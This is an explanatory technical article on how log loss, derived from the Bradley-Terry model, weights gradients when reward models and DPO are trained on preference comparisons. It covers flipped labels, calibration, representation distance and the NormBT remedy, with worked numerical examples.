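# How log loss shapes gradients when training reward models on preference comparisons

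## Reward models, preference comparisons and log loss

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating how good the response is. Developers of language models train reward models because nobody can write down a formula for a helpful or well-judged answer, but most people can pick the better of two answers. After training on many such choices, a reward model can score new responses. Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known with the release of ChatGPT. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the basic pipeline, in which developers first train a language model to follow instructions, then collect preferences and fit a reward model to them, and finally adjust the language model so that its responses score higher.

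The fitting step needs a loss function, a formula that measures how much the scores disagree with the recorded preferences. The usual choice is log loss, which determines how much each preference changes the model during training.

### Collecting comparisons and using the scores

The training data consists of comparisons, each containing a prompt, two responses and a label that records which response the annotator preferred. The preferred response is called the chosen one and the other the rejected one. Typically, the annotator chats with a language model, receives two replies and marks a preference, often on a graded scale. Some early projects used eight levels, from a strong preference for one response to a strong preference for the other, with no midpoint for ties. Lambert notes that developers still reduced these grades to a binary label before training the reward model.

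Labels can come from language models or programs as well as people. For UltraFeedback, a widely used open dataset, a strong language model rated several responses to each prompt, and the usual recipe pairs the highest-rated response with a randomly picked lower-rated one. In mathematics, a program can pair a correct solution with an incorrect one. A label only marks one response as better than the other, so both may be wrong or both may be fine. Sometimes the two barely differ. To show how noisy preference data can be, Lambert reproduces a pair of ChatGPT replies with nearly the same content.

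A trained reward model can be used in reinforcement learning, where the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and an optimizer makes high-scoring responses more likely while a penalty keeps the language model close to where it started. In rejection sampling, which is simpler, the developer samples perhaps 10 to 30 responses per prompt and fine-tunes the language model on the top-scoring ones. Best-of-N sampling gives the user the highest-scoring of N responses and requires no further training. Many researchers compare reward models directly using RewardBench. *Evaluating Reward Models for Language Modeling* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) introduced it as a test set of comparisons in four categories (Chat, Chat-Hard, Safety, Reasoning), scored by how often the reward model ranks the chosen response above the rejected one.

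### From the Bradley-Terry model to log loss

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model. They add a small linear layer that turns the vector computed at the last token of the response (a token is a word or a piece of one) into a single number, the score. The score has no meaning before training, and training requires an assumption about how scores relate to preferences. The standard assumption is the Bradley-Terry model, published in 1952.

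Under the Bradley-Terry model every item i has a positive strength pᵢ, and a judge prefers i to j with probability pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ). Strengths must be positive, which is awkward for a network whose output can be any number, so one writes pᵢ = exp(rᵢ) and works with the score rᵢ. Dividing top and bottom by exp(rᵢ) gives

P(i preferred to j) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(rᵢ − rⱼ))) = σ(rᵢ − rⱼ).

The function σ is the sigmoid, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) points out that chess ratings work similarly, since the difference between two players' Elo points is used to estimate the probability that one beats the other.

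Write Δ for the reward gap, the score of the chosen response minus the score of the rejected one. The model then gives the recorded preference a probability of σ(Δ). Maximum likelihood, the usual way to fit a statistical model, picks the parameters that make the recorded labels as probable as possible. If the labels are independent of one another, the probability of the whole dataset is the product

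σ(Δ₁) · σ(Δ₂) · … · σ(Δ_N).

Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum without moving the location of the maximum. Changing the sign turns maximizing into minimizing, and dividing by N gives an average:

L = −(1/N) · [log σ(Δ₁) + log σ(Δ₂) + … + log σ(Δ_N)].

Each comparison therefore contributes a log loss of −log σ(Δ), where log is the natural logarithm. Some code and papers write this in the equivalent form log(1 + exp(−Δ)). *Characterizing, Evaluating, and Optimizing Complex Reasoning* (2026) describes log loss as the default objective for training reward models on pairs.

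Lambert stresses that this derivation takes the logarithm before the average, and that maximizing the average probability would be a different objective. Suppose one model gives the recorded preferences in two comparisons probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and another gives both 0.5. The average probability is 0.5 for both models, but the average log loss is 1.20 for the first and 0.69 for the second, because the comparison at 0.1 has a loss of 2.30. As a consequence of maximum likelihood, log loss heavily penalizes a model that confidently contradicts a label, whether or not the label is correct.

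The same formula has an older name. Rearranging the Bradley-Terry equation gives

log(P / (1 − P)) = rᵢ − rⱼ,

the form in which *Towards Data-Centric RLHF* (2024) states the model. The left side is the log-odds of the preference, and predicting a yes-or-no outcome through its log-odds is what logistic regression does. Zhao (2026), in *From Approximation to Emergence*, accordingly describes reward-model training as "logistic regression on reward differences". With a linear layer on top, the gap equals that layer's weights multiplied by the difference between the two responses' vectors. If a developer froze the rest of the network, the exercise would be textbook logistic regression with that difference as its input and no intercept. In practice the vectors change during training as well.

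The loss depends only on the gap between the two responses' scores, so the data don't fix the absolute level of the scores. Adding 100 to the score of every response to a prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) proves that, under its assumptions and with enough comparisons, the estimated reward converges to the true one up to an additive constant. The constant is harmless for best-of-N, since all N responses share a prompt. It can cause problems in the variant of rejection sampling that pools responses to many prompts and keeps the highest scores overall, because the comparisons don't determine how a response to one prompt should score against a response to another.

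The labels do constrain the scale of the scores, because doubling every score doubles every gap and makes every prediction more confident.

### One comparison and one training step

Suppose the reward model gives the chosen response 1.5 and the rejected response 0.5. The gap is Δ = 1. The predicted probability of the recorded preference is

σ(1) = 1 / (1 + exp(−1)) = 1 / 1.368 ≈ 0.73,

and the log loss is −log 0.73 ≈ 0.31. Scores of 101.5 and 100.5 would give exactly the same result. If the label had gone the other way, the gap would be −1, the probability 0.27 and the loss 1.31. A model with no opinion, Δ = 0, has a loss of 0.69.

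A network computes its scores from many adjustable values, its parameters. The gradient of the loss gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would change if that parameter increased slightly. In each training step, the optimizer averages the gradient over a batch of comparisons and uses it to adjust all the parameters slightly to lower the loss. Comparisons with larger gradients have more influence on this adjustment. With log loss, a comparison's loss falls at a rate of σ(−Δ) as its gap Δ grows. This rate is the comparison's gradient weight, which is 0.27 in the example. According to Lambert, developers most often pass through the data only once, to avoid overfitting.

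### Direct preference optimization uses the same loss

Much of the research on wrong preference labels trained no separate reward model. It used direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, derived from the reinforcement-learning stage of RLHF. That stage looks for a language model π that earns high reward r without moving far from a reference model π_ref, normally the model from which training starts. A coefficient β sets the price of moving. For a prompt x and response y, the best such model has a known form:

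π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x),

where Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

Computing Z(x) would mean summing over every possible response, which is hopeless. But Z(x) depends only on the prompt, so it drops out of the gap between two responses to that prompt, just as the added 100 did above. What remains is

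Δ = β · (log[π(chosen)/π_ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected)/π_ref(rejected)]),

and DPO minimizes −log σ(Δ) with this gap. A scaled log-probability ratio has taken the place of the score. With β = 0.1, for instance, a language model that has raised the log-probability of the chosen response by 4 and lowered that of the rejected one by 6 has a gap of 0.1 × 10 = 1, and its predicted probability and loss are again 0.73 and 0.31.

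Anything that follows from the shape of log loss as a function of Δ, including the gradient weight at a given gap, therefore holds for both methods. But a gradient step can change the parameters, and through them the scores of other responses, quite differently in each. Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, trained both kinds of reward model on UltraFeedback, starting from the same six language models of 1 to 8 billion parameters. The DPO-style rewards lost more accuracy when the test responses were paraphrased or translated, but did as well or better when tested on mathematics or code. Razin and colleagues explain that a conventional reward model learns through its internal vectors, which tend to be similar for responses with similar meaning, while a DPO-style reward depends more on the particular tokens. Raising the DPO-style reward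 for one response may therefore leave the reward for a rewording unchanged, or even lower it.

They also tested a rival explanation, that DPO-style rewards do worse because the same network must learn to generate good responses as well as recognize them. On a puzzle about finding closed routes through a graph, the DPO-style model told valid routes from invalid ones in 99.3% of test comparisons, compared with 98.0% for the conventional reward model, but it generated no valid routes. It could therefore learn to judge routes without learning to generate them, which makes the rival explanation look weak.

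A DPO run normally starts from the reference model, so every gap is zero at the first step and every comparison begins with the same gradient weight. A reward model's new linear layer doesn't guarantee this. DPO can also widen the gap while lowering the probability of both responses, as long as the rejected one falls further. Lambert calls this preference displacement. A reward model can likewise lower both scores, but it generates no text, so this has no direct effect on what a user reads. Because of these differences, a finding about wrong labels under DPO is good evidence about the loss but weaker evidence about how much accuracy a reward model would lose if trained on the same labels.

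### Three reasons for a misranked comparison

A comparison is misranked when the model scores the rejected response above the chosen one, which makes Δ negative. This can happen for different reasons. Suppose a prompt asks for a summary of a contract.

- The model is wrong. One summary is short and accurate, the other long with an incorrect date, and the annotator rightly picked the short one. The model prefers the long one because longer answers usually won in its training data.
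- The label is flipped, meaning that it records the opposite of what the annotator would say on careful judgment. The summaries are the same, the model ranks them correctly, but the annotator skimmed and missed the date.
- People disagree. Both summaries are accurate, one brief and one detailed. Some readers want the first and some the second, nobody has made a mistake, and the model happens to side with the readers whose opinion the dataset did not record.

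If Δ = −1 in all three cases, the loss is 1.31 in each and the gradient with respect to Δ is the same. The resulting update is clearly what the developer wants only in the first case. In the second, it trains the model towards an error, and in the third, towards one group's answer to a question on which people disagree.

When two answers' scores differ by 1, the Bradley-Terry model predicts that 27 of every 100 labels will favor the lower-scored answer, so a single contrary label doesn't prove that anything has gone wrong. The predicted share of contrary labels falls quickly as the gap grows, but careless labeling doesn't become rarer at the same rate. For this reason, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* added an assumption that people answer at random 10% of the time. Unlike standard log loss, this keeps the predicted probability of either answer from falling below 5%, however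 far apart the scores are.

Disagreement between annotators fits the Bradley-Terry model even less well. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) lists the absence of annotator effects as one of the model's assumptions and notes that real data often violate these assumptions. Zhao objects to treating every disagreement as logistic noise because averaging can erase a minority's preferences. Lambert and colleagues attribute accuracy ceilings of 60 to 70% on older preference test sets to disagreement between annotators. One label per comparison is not enough to tell which of the three reasons applies. That takes more labels on the same pair or an independent check on the answer.

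## How much weight log loss gives each comparison

The gradient weight of 0.27 in the earlier example comes from differentiating the log loss. This weight depends only on the reward gap, not on why the model's prediction differs from the label.

### Deriving the weight

Start from log loss in the form log(1 + exp(−Δ)). The derivative of log u is the derivative of u divided by u. Here u = 1 + exp(−Δ), and its derivative is −exp(−Δ), so

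dL/dΔ = −exp(−Δ) / (1 + exp(−Δ)).

Multiplying top and bottom by exp(Δ) gives

dL/dΔ = −1 / (1 + exp(Δ)) = −σ(−Δ).

Gradient descent moves against the derivative, so it increases the gap Δ, with a gradient weight of σ(−Δ). This weight equals 1 − σ(Δ), which is the probability the model assigns to the opposite of the recorded preference.

Differentiating once more gives σ(Δ)σ(−Δ), the curvature of the loss. It measures how quickly the weight falls as the gap grows.

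| Reward gap Δ | Probability of the recorded preference | Log loss | Gradient weight | Curvature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.982 | 0.018 | 0.018 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.881 | 0.127 | 0.119 | 0.105 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.693 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| −2 | 0.119 | 2.127 | 0.881 | 0.105 |
| −4 | 0.018 | 4.018 | 0.982 | 0.018 |

The weights at Δ and −Δ add up to 1, and the weight at −Δ is exp(Δ) times the weight at Δ. This ratio matters when someone swaps labels on purpose. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) describes a method for removing biases from reward models by reweighting the training pairs. When the method gives a pair a negative weight, the researchers implement it by swapping the chosen and rejected responses. They show that the swap multiplies the pair's gradient by −exp(Δ), where Δ is the gap before the swap. At a gap of 2, the swapped pair's gradient therefore points the opposite way and is 7.4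 times as large as the original. At a gap of −2, it is only 0.14 times as large. Swapping the responses is thus different from applying the negative weight directly, and the researchers describe their treatment of the problem as preliminary.

### A batch of 100 comparisons

Suppose a batch contains 100 comparisons. The model ranks 75 of them correctly, each with a gap of 2, and misranks the other 25, each with a gap of −2. The total weights are

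- 75 × 0.119 = 8.9 for the correctly ranked comparisons,
- 25 × 0.881 = 22.0 for the misranked ones.

The misranked quarter of the batch carries 71% of the weight. Its share of the loss is higher still, at 85%.

These shares depend on how far apart the scores are, even if accuracy stays at 75%. If every correctly ranked comparison has a gap of 1 and every misranked one has a gap of −1, the misranked comparisons get 48% of the total weight. With gaps of 4 and −4, they get 95%. If every gap is zero, as at the first step of a DPO run, each comparison has a weight of 0.5. As training spreads the scores out, the weight shifts towards the comparisons that the model still misranks.

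A comparison's share of the weight can differ from its share of the resulting change in the model, because gradients from different comparisons can reinforce one another or cancel.

### The weight levels off at 1

The gradient weight stays below 1, even though log loss grows without limit as the gap becomes more negative. A comparison with a gap of −10 has a loss of 10.0, about two and a half times the loss at −4, but its gradient weight is 0.99995, less than 2% above the weight at −4.

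The reason is that two effects cancel. Write p = σ(Δ) for the probability of the recorded preference. The loss, −log p, has a slope of −1/p with respect to p, and at a gap of −10 this is about −22,000. But the sigmoid is almost flat there, and p rises by only about 0.000045 per unit of Δ. In general the sigmoid's slope is p(1 − p), so the product is

−(1/p) · p(1 − p) = −(1 − p),

whose size never exceeds 1. Buja, Stuetzle and Shen (2005), in *Loss Functions for Binary Class Probability Estimation and Classification*, use the term "canonical" for a loss and a probability function that fit together in this way. They prove that every canonical pairing has a loss with a slope of at most 1. The exponential loss exp(−Δ), familiar from an older technique called boosting, has no such limit, and its slope at −10 is about 22,000.

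Because of this ceiling, one extreme comparison can't overwhelm a batch. A pair misranked by 10 weighs as much as two exact ties, or about eight correctly ranked pairs with a gap of 2. But the weight also never falls as the misranking grows, so a mislabeled pair gets almost the full weight when the model is nearly certain of the opposite ranking.

A comparison's gradient weight stays large until the model ranks the pair correctly and then shrinks, so the gap grows quickly at first and slowly later. If a developer could adjust a single gap directly, increasing it by 0.1 times its gradient weight at each step, the gap would take about 50 steps to go from −4 to 0 and about another 575 to reach 4.

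### Near-ties have the largest curvature

Roitman (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models*, a guide to models that make fast decisions in a single pass, gives the correct weight of 1 − σ(Δ) but then states that gradients are largest when the model gives the two responses similar scores. The weight at a tie is 0.5, about half the weight at a gap of −4. His statement would be true of a model that ranked every training pair as labeled, because the weight exceeds 0.5 only when the gap is negative. A developer who passes once through data that contain contrary labels can't expect to get such a model. Roitman also describes the weighting as implicit mining of hard examples, which is fair if "hard" includes every pair that the model ranks against its label, for whatever reason.

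Near-ties have the largest curvature, 0.25. The curvature equals the slope of the sigmoid, so moving a score gap by 1 changes the predicted probability by at most 25 percentage points. *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) uses this limit to bound how far errors in individual scores can distort the predicted preferences.

Labels give a more precise estimate of the gap where the sigmoid is steep. Suppose 100 people independently label the same pair, and the developer estimates the gap from the share preferring each response. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the standard error is approximately 1/√(100 · p(1 − p)), which is 0.20 for a true gap of 0, 0.31 for a gap of 2, and 0.75 for a gap of 4. Estimating a gap of 4 as precisely as a gap of 0 would take about 14 times as many labels. About 98 of 100 people prefer the better response at a gap of 4, and about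 99 do at a gap of 5, so 100 labels can hardly distinguish the two gaps.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025) reach a similar conclusion for neural reward models in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, the conference version of *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*. Their bound on the error of an estimated gap has p(1 − p) in the denominator, so it becomes very loose when p is close to 0 or 1. They conclude that developers should compare responses that are "relatively close in reward".

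Closeness alone is a poor guide to choosing pairs, though. Two responses may have similar scores because they are nearly the same text, in which case a label on them reveals little about anything else. Shen, Sun and Ton (2025), in *Reviving The Classics*, make this precise by treating the reward model's last layer as logistic regression. They use Fisher information, the standard statistical measure of how much data reveal about a parameter. If the two responses have final-layer vectors φ₁ and φ₂, one comparison contributes

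p(1 − p) · (φ₁ − φ₂)(φ₁ − φ₂)ᵀ.

The first factor is the curvature, and the second is a matrix that records how far apart the vectors are and in which directions. A comparison is informative if its outcome is uncertain and the responses differ in ways that the rest of the data haven't covered. Shen and colleagues illustrate the first condition with chess, where a game between a world champion and a beginner reveals little about the strength of either.

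The review *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025) describes choosing near-ties, the pairs the model is least certain about, as a common approach. Shen and colleagues tested it against seven other selection rules on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness datasets, using three language models of 2 to 8 billion parameters. In each round they drew 500 prompts, selected between 125 and 1,000 pairs to label, and retrained a small network on all the labels so far. Two versions of a rule called D-optimal design did best. The rule maximizes the determinant of the summed information matrix, so it favors variety as well as uncertainty. Both versions beat choosing near-ties at ranking responses and at picking the best of 500, and their results varied less between runs.

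All the selection rules worked better when the candidate pairs could include responses to different prompts, and the near-tie rule improved most. This may be because responses to different prompts can have similar scores but very different vectors. These experiments used labels from a reward model, so they don't show how well the rules would work if human annotators made more careless mistakes on close pairs.

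That possibility matters because *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* assumes that annotators find close pairs harder. It recommends comparing responses to different prompts, partly because their true rewards tend to differ more, which makes more of the labels correct. Shen and colleagues settle on moderate differences in reward, since a wide gap makes it easier to learn which response is better but a narrow one makes it easier to learn by how much.

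### Where the pulls balance

Now suppose that many annotators label the same pair of responses, A and B, and a share q of them prefers A. Let d be A's score minus B's, and let p = σ(d) be the predicted probability that an annotator prefers A. Each label for A pushes d up with a weight of 1 − p. Each label for B pushes d down with a weight of p. The average pull on d is

q(1 − p) − (1 − q)p = q − p.

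The net pull raises d if the model underestimates A's share of the labels and lowers d if the model overestimates it. The pulls balance at p = q, where the prediction is calibrated.

With 80 of 100 labels for A, the gradients balance at p = 0.8, or d = log 4 ≈ 1.39. The 80 labels for A then push d up with a weight of 0.2 each, and the 20 labels for B push it down with a weight of 0.8 each, so each side totals 16. The minority's labels carry half the weight at any split, because a split of q to 1 − q gives each side q(1 − q) per label collected. Even a perfectly calibrated model therefore has half its weight on misranked comparisons, so a large share there does not prove there is a problem.

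In the batch of 100, the share was 71% because the model was overconfident. It gave its preferred response an 88% chance of winning in every comparison, but agreed with only 75% of the labels. If the developer could change only the scale of the scores, the loss would be lowest with score gaps of about 1.1 and −1.1. The model would then give its preferred response a 75% chance of winning, and the two groups would have equal total weight.

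The expected gradient depends on the error in the predicted probability, which can be small even when the error in the score gap is large. *PILAF* (Feng, Kwiatkowski and colleagues, 2025) uses this fact for DPO, where the expected gradient contains the true preference probability minus the predicted one. Suppose the model's gap is too small by 2. The difference in probability is 0.46 if the true gap is 1 and the model's is −1, but 0.10 if the true gap is 4 and the model's is 2. Training therefore corrects scores slowly where nearly all annotators agree.

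To compensate, Feng and colleagues changed how the language model generates responses for labeling. For some pairs, they sample one response from a version of the model tilted towards high reward and the other from a version tilted towards low reward. In the theoretical form of the scheme, a pair's chance of selection, relative to ordinary sampling, is proportional to 1/(σ(Δ)σ(−Δ)). Wide gaps therefore appear more often, which exactly offsets the low curvature there and makes the expected pull approximately proportional to the error in the gap. A simplified version reduced annotation and computing costs by over 40% when they trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model through repeated rounds of DPO, using a reward model in place of annotators. Favoring wide gaps runs against the advice to compare close responses, but the aims differ. Sun and colleagues want an accurate estimate of each gap,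 whereas Feng and colleagues want the language model's true reward to rise as fast as possible.

Most preference datasets have only one label per pair. Taken alone, such a pair has q = 1 and its pull never reaches zero, so log loss would keep widening its gap forever, ever more slowly. Pulls can balance only because different comparisons affect the same scores, so the balance applies to sums of pulls rather than to each pair.

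An example from *Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) shows what this can do. Annotators compare three responses, A, B and C, equally often. With one choice of the example's free parameter, 52.5% prefer A to B, 52.5% prefer A to C, and 62.2% prefer B to C. No three scores reproduce all of these percentages. The best Bradley-Terry fit balances the pulls on each response:

| Comparison | Share of labels q | Predicted share p | q − p |
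|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 52.5% | 48.4% | +4.1 points |
| A over C | 52.5% | 56.6% | −4.1 points |
| B over C | 62.2% | 58.2% | +4.1 points |

The A–B labels push A's score up exactly as hard as the A–C labels push it down, and the pushes on B's and C's scores balance in the same way. The fitted model ranks B above A, even though most annotators who compared the two directly preferred A. Minimizing log loss leads to calibrated predictions for every pair only if some set of scores can express all those predictions and the network can learn those scores.

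With many other losses, a pair's pulls cancel at the same value of p as with log loss. *An Analysis of Loss Functions for Binary Classification and Regression* (2023) shows that, for a broad class of losses, the gradient is the log loss gradient multiplied by a function with the same value at Δ and −Δ. This function changes the overall strength of the pulls but not the value of p at which they cancel.

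### Log loss as a sum over decision thresholds

Buja and colleagues' analysis gives another way to see which predictions log loss emphasizes. Suppose someone chooses response A over B only if the predicted probability that A is preferred exceeds a threshold c. The penalty is c for choosing A when the annotator prefers B, and 1 − c for choosing B when the annotator prefers A. With these penalties, it is best to choose A whenever the true probability exceeds c.

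Buja and colleagues show that log loss adds up these costs over all thresholds between 0 and 1, with a weight of 1/(c(1 − c)) on threshold c. One can check this for a label that favors A. If the model predicts p, the person wrongly passes over A at every threshold above p, at a cost of 1 − c each time. The total is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) · 1/(c(1 − c)) dc = ∫ₚ¹ (1/c) dc = −log p.

Log loss gives a weight of 4 to a threshold of 0.5, about 11 to 0.9 and about 101 to 0.99. Buja and colleagues conclude that log loss has a "heavy reliance on extreme probability estimates". Accuracy, the measure RewardBench uses, depends only on the threshold of 0.5. A developer who trains with log loss therefore also fits distinctions that don't affect which response ranks higher, such as the difference between a 98% and a 99.5% preference.

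This emphasis may seem to conflict with a gradient weight that levels off at 1. The difference lies in the scale. On the scale of the reward gap, thresholds near 0 and 1 spread out, since moving from 0.99 to 0.999 takes about as large a change in the gap as moving from 0.9 to 0.99. Substituting c = σ(t) turns the weight 1/(c(1 − c)) into a constant, so log loss gives equal weight to equal stretches of the gap. The loss at Δ is then

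∫_Δ^∞ σ(−t) dt,

which is the sum of the gradient weights from Δ upwards. For a badly misranked pair these weights are close to 1, and each further unit of misranking adds about 1 to the loss.

Buja and colleagues define a family of losses, known as proper scoring rules, whose expected value is lowest at the true probability. The family includes both log loss and the squared error between the predicted probability and the label. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* therefore goes too far in calling log loss "almost necessary" for developers who want accurate probabilities. The paper also argues that ranking responses doesn't require such accuracy. Log loss has a practical advantage when the model computes probabilities with a sigmoid, because it is convex in the gap (its curvature is never negative), whereas squared error isn't. Reid and Williamson (2010),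 in *Composite Binary Losses*, later gave a more general treatment of combining a proper loss with a function that links scores to probabilities.

Emphasis on extreme probabilities matters most when the model can't fit the true probabilities everywhere. Buja and colleagues demonstrate this with an artificial dataset of 4,000 points. For any threshold, a straight line separates the points with true probabilities above it from those below, but the line's angle changes with the threshold. Ordinary logistic regression can produce only parallel lines, and its line for a threshold of 0.3 ran at nearly the correct angle for 0.5. A loss with its weight concentrated around 0.3 produced a line close to the correct one.

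Buja and colleagues also compared logistic regression with a loss tailored to high probabilities on diabetes data, over 400 random training and test splits. The tailored loss had significantly lower weighted error at a threshold of 0.95, a borderline advantage at 0.90, and slightly higher error at 0.50. They expect flexible models to benefit less from tailoring than linear ones, since flexible models have less need to sacrifice accuracy at one threshold for accuracy at another. By that reasoning, a large reward model should lose little from log loss's emphasis on extreme predictions, although the experiments covered only linear models and classification trees.

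## From the weight on a comparison to the change in the model

The gradient weight measures how hard a comparison pulls on its own reward gap. But a developer can't adjust the gap directly, only the network's parameters. By the chain rule, the gradient of one comparison's loss with respect to the parameters is

∇L = −σ(−Δ) · ∇Δ.

The second factor, ∇Δ, is the gradient of the reward gap, which measures how fast the gap changes with each parameter. It varies from pair to pair, so two comparisons with the same weight can change the model by very different amounts.

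### Representation distance

Xie, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *When Distance Distracts*, analyze what determines the size of the second factor. With a linear score layer, Δ = w·(h_c − h_r), where w holds the layer's weights and h_c and h_r are the final-layer vectors for the chosen and rejected responses. The derivative of this gap with respect to w is h_c − h_r, so the gradient at the score layer has length

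σ(−Δ) · ‖h_c − h_r‖.

The second term, the representation distance, is the distance between the model's final-layer vectors for the two responses. This formula is exact. Hong, Lee and colleagues (2025) had derived it a few months earlier in *On the Robustness of Reward Models for Language Model Alignment*.

For the rest of the network, which holds almost all the parameters, Xie and colleagues have only an upper bound. The gradient there depends on how differently the two vectors respond to a change in the parameters. They assume that this difference is at most L times the representation distance, a smoothness assumption. The full gradient is then no longer than

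σ(−Δ) · ‖h_c − h_r‖ · √(1 + L²‖w‖²).

Under this assumption, a small distance means a small gradient, but the gradient isn't necessarily large when the distance is. The assumption can fail because two texts may have nearly the same final vector even though the earlier layers process them differently.

Measurements support the link better than the bound does. Xie and colleagues measured the correlation between the representation distance and the length of ∇Δ over all parameters. It was 0.93 for Google's gemma-2b-it. For Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, it was 0.68 at the start of reward-model training and 0.93 after some training. Among RewardBench pairs with nearly equal reward gaps, gradients were longer where the distance was larger. The Reasoning category had the smallest distances on average and the smallest gradients.

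### Two equally misranked pairs

In one pair that Xie and colleagues reproduce, the task is to write a Go function that returns the largest prime factor of a non-prime number n. The chosen answer tests whether each divisor j is prime. The rejected answer is the same code with one letter changed, so that it tests n instead and returns 1 for every permitted input. In a pair from the Safety category, by contrast, the chosen response refuses a harmful request and the rejected one complies.

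Suppose the model misranks both pairs with a gap of −1, so each has a weight of 0.73. Suppose also that the representation distance is 2 for the code pair and 20 for the safety pair, which are made-up values. The score-layer gradients then have lengths of 1.5 and 14.6. If the model instead ranked the safety pair correctly with a gap of 2, that pair's gradient would have a length of 2.4, which is still longer than the misranked code pair's.

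The effect on the reward gaps is more unequal still. A gradient step of size η on the score layer adds η · σ(−Δ) · (h_c − h_r) to w, which raises the comparison's own gap by

η · σ(−Δ) · ‖h_c − h_r‖².

The distance affects both the size of the step and how much the gap changes for a step of a given size. With η = 0.001, the gap moves from −1 to about −0.71 for the safety pair but only to about −0.997 for the code pair, a change about a hundred times smaller.

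The distance also limits the weight, because the gap can't exceed ‖w‖ times the distance in either direction. If w has length 1 and the two vectors are only 0.2 apart, the gap lies between −0.2 and 0.2 and the weight between 0.45 and 0.55. The model can't rank such a pair confidently, rightly or wrongly, until training has moved the vectors apart.

Xie and colleagues call the influence of distance a bias. That label is debatable, because the influence follows from maximum likelihood, and a pair's Fisher information about the score layer also grows with the squared distance. Their objection is stronger when the vectors themselves need to improve. A small distance can mean that two responses are near-duplicates with nothing to learn from, or that the network has missed a decisive bug, and log loss does not distinguish between these cases.

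### Dividing out the distance

Their remedy, NormBT, multiplies each comparison's log loss by

μ / (‖h_c − h_r‖ + ε),

where μ is a running average of the representation distance and ε is a small constant that prevents division by zero. (This ε is unrelated to the flip rate.) After each batch, the new μ is 0.9 times the old one plus 0.1 times the batch's mean distance. Training treats the whole factor as a constant, so the network gains nothing by changing the distance just to shrink the factor. Dividing by the length of ∇Δ itself would be more exact, but would require an extra backward pass for each comparison.

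With μ = 10, NormBT multiplies the code pair's gradient by 5 and the safety pair's by 0.5, which gives both score-layer gradients a length of 7.3. The safety pair's gap still moves ten times as far as the code pair's, because NormBT removes only one of the two factors of distance. The multiplier doesn't depend on which response the annotator preferred, so the gradients from opposing labels on a pair still cancel at the calibrated prediction. But when the network can't fit all the pairs, NormBT changes the compromise among them.

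Xie and colleagues trained the two base models above on two datasets of 80,000 comparisons each, a random subset of Unified-Feedback and the curated Skywork-Reward-Preference-80K-v0.2. They updated all parameters in a single pass and tuned the learning rate for the log loss baselines. The table gives accuracy on RewardBench in percent.

| Base model and training data | Average, log loss | Average, NormBT | Reasoning, log loss | Reasoning, NormBT |
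|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B, Unified-Feedback | 72.25 | 73.57 | 75.41 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3B, Unified-Feedback | 75.24 | 76.96 | 71.70 | 76.93 |
| Gemma 2B, Skywork | 78.63 | 80.12 | 77.46 | 80.71 |
| Llama 3B, Skywork | 80.31 | 81.48 | 67.05 | 74.60 |

The 75.24 doesn't match the four category scores printed beside it, which average 74.70, so the gain in that row may be 2.3 points rather than 1.7.

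Most of the improvement comes from Reasoning. For Gemma on Unified-Feedback, Reasoning accounts for the whole gain, because Chat rose by 0.56 points and Chat-Hard fell by 0.55. Llama trained on Skywork lost 2.2 points in Chat and 1.1 in Safety, where pairs tend to be far apart and NormBT reduces their influence. A repeat with five random seeds on 40,000 Unified-Feedback comparisons gave similar results. Reasoning rose by 5.2 points (±2.1) and the average by 1.5 (±0.6), while no other category changed by much more than half a point.

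NormBT also improved best-of-N selection. For each of 1,000 held-out prompts, the Gemma reward models chose among up to 402 responses, and a 7-billion-parameter reward model graded the choices. The NormBT model's choices scored higher than those of every baseline, including versions of log loss with margins or label smoothing. The grader was trained on the full Unified-Feedback dataset, so this test measures agreement with a larger model trained on similar labels, not with people.

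Scores depend heavily on the details of the scaling. In the Gemma and Unified-Feedback setting, replacing the distance between last-token vectors with cosine similarity gave an average score of 71.88, and using vectors averaged over all tokens gave 69.68, both below plain log loss. Without the running average, the score fell to 67.78, with Reasoning at 65.04. Xie and colleagues attribute this to drift in the representation distances during training. Removing the running average also changes the size of every update, so a poorly matched learning rate may explain part of the drop.

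These datasets favor NormBT because a small distance was more likely to indicate a hard pair than a meaningless one. Annotators or curators had checked most of the pairs, and the researchers had removed pairs with tied ratings. Xie and colleagues acknowledge that noisy data or data with many near-duplicates may need extra handling. If annotators often mislabel close pairs, NormBT amplifies those mistakes too.

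### How the weights change during training

At the start of training, nearly all comparisons have weights close to 0.5. Hong and colleagues describe the usual initialization, in which the score layer's parameters are random with variance 1/(H + 1), where H is the number of entries in the final-layer vector. With H = 2,048 and a representation distance of 20, a typical initial score gap is about 0.44 in either direction, giving weights of 0.39 and 0.61. Early differences in gradient length between comparisons therefore come mostly from the second factor.

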